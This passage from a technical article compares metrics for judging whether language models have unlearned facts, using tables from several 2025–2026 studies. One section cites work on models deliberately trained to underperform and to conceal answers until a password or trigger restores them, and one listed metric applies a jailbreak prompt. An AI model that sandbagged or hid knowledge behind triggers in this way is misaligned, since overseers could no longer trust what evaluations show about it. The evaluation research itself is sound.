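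Small gaps in the table mean little. With 30 models per group, an AUC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.04 if the models are independent. The error is probably larger here, because each training run supplied two of the models. The difference between 0.95 for truth ratio and 0.92 for extraction strength may well be due to chance.

### A repeat with a different formula

Lee, Kim and Jo repeated the test in 2026 with 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models. They kept the definition of faithfulness but objected to the robustness ratios, which penalise a score for rising too much and never for falling. Compression can make a model write worse, for instance, so its ROUGE score drops although it has forgotten nothing more. Under the old formula, a metric that fell to nearly zero for every compressed model would get full marks. Their replacements treat both directions alike:

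$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}, \qquad R = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{unlearned}} - \Delta_{\text{retrained}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}| + |\Delta_{\text{retrained}}|}.$$

The old $Q$ is 1 if a score falls from 0.40 to 0.20 after compression, and 0.5 if it rises from 0.20 to 0.40. The new $Q$ is 0.67 in both cases.

| Metric | Faithfulness, 2026 | Robustness, 2026 | Robustness, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
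| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.97 | 0.93 | – |
| Logit lens | 0.93 | 0.88 | – |
| Extraction strength | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Exact memorization | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Min-K% | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| LOSS | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| ZLib | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Fisher information | 0.71 | 0.72 | – |
| Min-K%++ | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
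| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| ROUGE after a jailbreak prompt | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE against a paraphrased answer | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| CKA | 0.65 | 0.03 | – |

Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight, and CKA measures how similar two models' hidden states are overall. The other four metrics were membership scores rescaled against the retrained model. Their faithfulness ranged from 0.80 to 0.89 and their robustness from 0.60 to 0.72.

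The two studies' faithfulness rankings agree closely, with a correlation of about 0.97 across the 12 metrics that both tested, although individual scores moved by as much as 0.08. The robustness results changed far more. Truth ratio fell from third overall among those 12 metrics to ninth, mainly because its relearning score dropped from 0.43 to 0.23.

The change of formula can't explain all of these changes in score, so the two sets of unlearned models must also differ. When an unlearned model gains more than the retrained one, the new $R$ is always higher than the old. Lee, Kim and Jo attribute ROUGE's poor relearning score (0.20, down from 0.48) to such rapid gains, so the old formula would have scored those models even lower. The compression score for LOSS rose from 0.48 to 0.94, but the change of formula could raise an average of 0.48 to at most 0.65. One known difference between the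 sets is that Dorna and colleagues compressed only models unlearned at a low learning rate, where rounding undoes the most unlearning. Applying both formulas to the same models would isolate the effect of the formula.

The Unlearning Depth Score, which tests whether the original model can still use the unlearned model's hidden states, ranks first on both measures, and the logit lens ranks second. Both need the retrained model for their 0-to-1 scales. CKA and Fisher information also use the retrained model but score worse, so access to it doesn't guarantee a good metric. An auditor without the retrained model can't use the top two metrics, and the best remaining one in the table is extraction strength.

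### More forgetting is not better

Dorna and colleagues used the four metrics with the best overall scores to grade unlearning methods. They subtracted each from 1, so that higher means more forgotten, and took the harmonic mean. Two further scores measure how closely a model matches the retrained one under membership inference and how much utility it has kept. These are some of the results:

| Model | Forgetting | Match on membership | Utility |
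|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

The retrained model scores only 0.31 for forgetting, because a model can predict much of an answer without knowing the author. Suppose it predicts 80% of the tokens correctly from the question and the usual phrasing. One minus exact memorization is then 0.2, and even if the other three metrics were perfect, the harmonic mean would be only 0.5. GradDiff's 0.97 is therefore a sign of over-unlearning, while SimNPO's 0.32 is very close to the retrained model's score.

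Faithfulness can't reveal this problem because it depends only on whether taught models score higher than untaught ones, not on how low a score should go. When Dorna and colleagues left membership out of the ranking, GradDiff came first with 0.87. By the same formula, the retrained model would get about 0.47.

Choosing settings raises the same difficulty. Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 tuning trials and picked the best by forgetting and utility, because a developer normally has no retrained model to tune against. Lee, Kim and Jo used a formula that also included how closely each model matched the retrained model on membership tests. NPO's overall score then rose from 0.15 in the earlier ranking to 0.75, which put it second of eight methods. AltPO, which trains a model to prefer plausible false answers, rose from 0.15 to 0.78 and came first, while RMU fell from second to sixth. The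 studies differed in other ways too, but tuning for a forgetting score with no lower limit favors over-unlearned models, and a developer without the retrained model may not notice.

### Models that neither group includes

A high faithfulness score shows that a metric can distinguish models that learned the facts from models that were never trained on them. An auditor, however, needs to know whether a model that once learned the facts has lost them or still has them but no longer outputs them. OpenUnlearning's two groups contain no models of the latter kind, so they can't show how a metric would score one.

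Suppose every model trained on the target material has a ROUGE score above 0.7, and every model not trained on it scores between 0.3 and 0.5. Faithfulness is then a perfect 1, and 0.6 is a sensible cut-off. A model that refuses every question scores near zero, so it passes as having unlearned the material, even though its weights may still contain all of it.

The 400 unlearned models surely include some that suppress knowledge they still hold, but nobody knows which, because Dorna and colleagues know only how they made each model. The robustness test therefore treats a quick return of knowledge as evidence that the metric missed something. That makes sense if the metric is supposed to measure what the weights contain. If the claim is only that the model doesn't disclose the knowledge, a score that rises when the model is compressed and starts reciting again is correct both before and after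 compression, but the test still penalises the metric.

The comparison between metrics isn't quite even, either. Each metric is tested only on the models it classes as unlearned, so a strict metric and a lenient one are tested on different models. The lenient metric's set is likely to include more models whose knowledge comes back easily.

A third group would need to contain models that demonstrably hold an answer but don't give it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses such models, including some trained to underperform deliberately. A prompt, password or trigger restores their answers without changing the weights, so the knowledge must have been there. The paper's method for reading hidden knowledge detects it in these models, but in models unlearned with RMU or NPO it finds no more than it does for facts a model never learned. The paper counts both methods as erasure because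 no prompt, password or trigger restores the answers, but it acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. Models that deliberately conceal answers would therefore be a useful addition to the test, though a metric that detects concealment could still miss knowledge that only further training brings out.

The test models also don't include any that unlearning has ruined. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) describes unlearned models that write nearly the same gibberish whatever the question and are strongly biased toward option A in multiple-choice tests. When the correct answers moved from position A to position D, GradDiff's unlearning score rose from 76 to 100, although the model had not changed. Testing a metric only on undamaged models, whether or not they were taught the material, would not reveal this weakness.

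### From invented authors to pretraining

Dorna and colleagues expect that metrics validated on their models can be used with more confidence elsewhere, but say the findings need extending to other setups. Lee, Kim and Jo also tested only TOFU. In TOFU, each fact appears in a handful of sentences, and the model trains on them for five or ten epochs just before the test. By contrast, *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that the model researchers usually unlearn on WMDP was never fine-tuned on the forget data, so its hazardous knowledge comes from its general training.

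The Hubble models, which Wei and colleagues pretrained with and without planted texts, offer some evidence on whether the ranking would carry over to text learned in pretraining. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the loss on Wikipedia passages differed significantly from the standard model's once a passage had appeared four times, but a test of verbatim extraction showed no difference until it had appeared 16 times. Extraction strength gives partial credit and may be more sensitive than that test, but the result suggests that an extraction metric could miss weaker memorization from pretraining, even if it outperforms LOSS on TOFU.

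The format of the test can even reverse a metric's result. Wei and colleagues planted in models' training data questions from WinoGrande, a test of choosing the word that completes a sentence. When they asked these questions in a new format, the models did worse than on questions they had never seen. A metric based on accuracy in that format would make a model appear to know less because it had trained on the material.

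Cut-off scores will probably transfer to other benchmarks and models less well than rankings. A model that doesn't know the answers still gets a high ROUGE score on TOFU because the answers are full sentences that repeat the question, while MUSE's answers are often a single word. A cut-off of 0.6 might suit TOFU, but on one-word answers it would count a model as having unlearned even if it still got half of them right. The Unlearning Depth Score has a similar but smaller problem. Its best cut-off was 0.77 for the one-billion-parameter model, but larger models that have seen the same share of the forget set score slightly lower.

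Even on TOFU, a model that passes the cut-off may not match the retrained one. Of the eight models Lee, Kim and Jo selected to represent the unlearning methods, only those from AltPO (0.82) and UNDIAL (0.87) exceeded 0.77, and the UNDIAL model failed to match the retrained one under membership inference.

Testing metrics directly on pretraining knowledge requires models whose pretraining data is known. Besides Hubble, Bordt and Pawelczyk pretrained a 2.7-billion-parameter Olmo model on 210 billion tokens with planted texts, some about an invented person. *Forget What Comes Next* uses this model to test unlearning. A few such models are enough to compare planted texts with unplanted ones, but not to form two groups of 30 models.

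*The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) avoids retraining by varying the questions instead of the models. It checks whether a metric can distinguish Harry Potter, which models have learned about, from TOFU's invented authors, whom no model should have learned about because nobody had written about them. A tester can run this check on any large model that gives her the access the metric needs. But the metric might respond to other differences between the two subjects, such as how common the Harry Potter names are in ordinary text. TOFU has also been public since January 2024, so newer models may have been trained on it. Even without these problems, the check only compares knowledge a model has with knowledge it never had, and doesn't cover knowledge that has been suppressed.

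### A test on models that read images

In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) applied the method to models that answer questions about pictures. They again trained models with and without the target facts, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of personal profiles with photographs. BLEU, which measures overlap in short runs of words, ranked first among 13 metrics, with 0.91 for faithfulness and 0.99 for robustness.

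The robustness figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because Chen and colleagues apply the ratio to a forgetting score, which is high when knowledge is low. Suppose compression raises a knowledge score from 0.10 to 0.20. On Dorna and colleagues' scale, $Q$ is 0.10/0.20, or 0.5. On the forgetting scale, the same change is a fall from 0.90 to 0.80, so $Q$ is 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89.

Faithfulness has the same definition in all three studies, which tested seven metrics in common:

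| Metric | TOFU, 2025 | TOFU, 2026 | Images, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| LOSS | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| ZLib | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

All seven metrics still did better than chance, so they carry over to some extent, but their ranking does not. Probability and ROUGE, which were among the weakest on TOFU, separated the image models best, and truth ratio dropped from first to fifth. The correlation between the 2025 ranking and the image ranking is about −0.3, whereas the rankings in the two TOFU studies agreed almost perfectly. The model, the data and the questions all changed at once, so it's unclear which matters most.

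In the image study, the metric with the highest faithfulness, 0.99, is a KS test that compares each model with the retrained one, so again only those who have a retrained model can use it. High robustness means little without faithfulness. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about the people to be forgotten had a robustness of 0.99 but a faithfulness of only 0.63. The original model answered 13.5% of these questions correctly and the retrained model 12.5%, so by this measure there was almost nothing to forget.

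Chen and colleagues' overall forgetting score, which combines several metrics, has the same weakness. The original model scored 0.687 and the retrained model 0.696, while gradient ascent scored 0.774 despite wrecking the model's general abilities. Extraction strength and the Unlearning Depth Score weren't among the 13 metrics tested, so nobody has yet shown whether either would still outperform other metrics outside TOFU.
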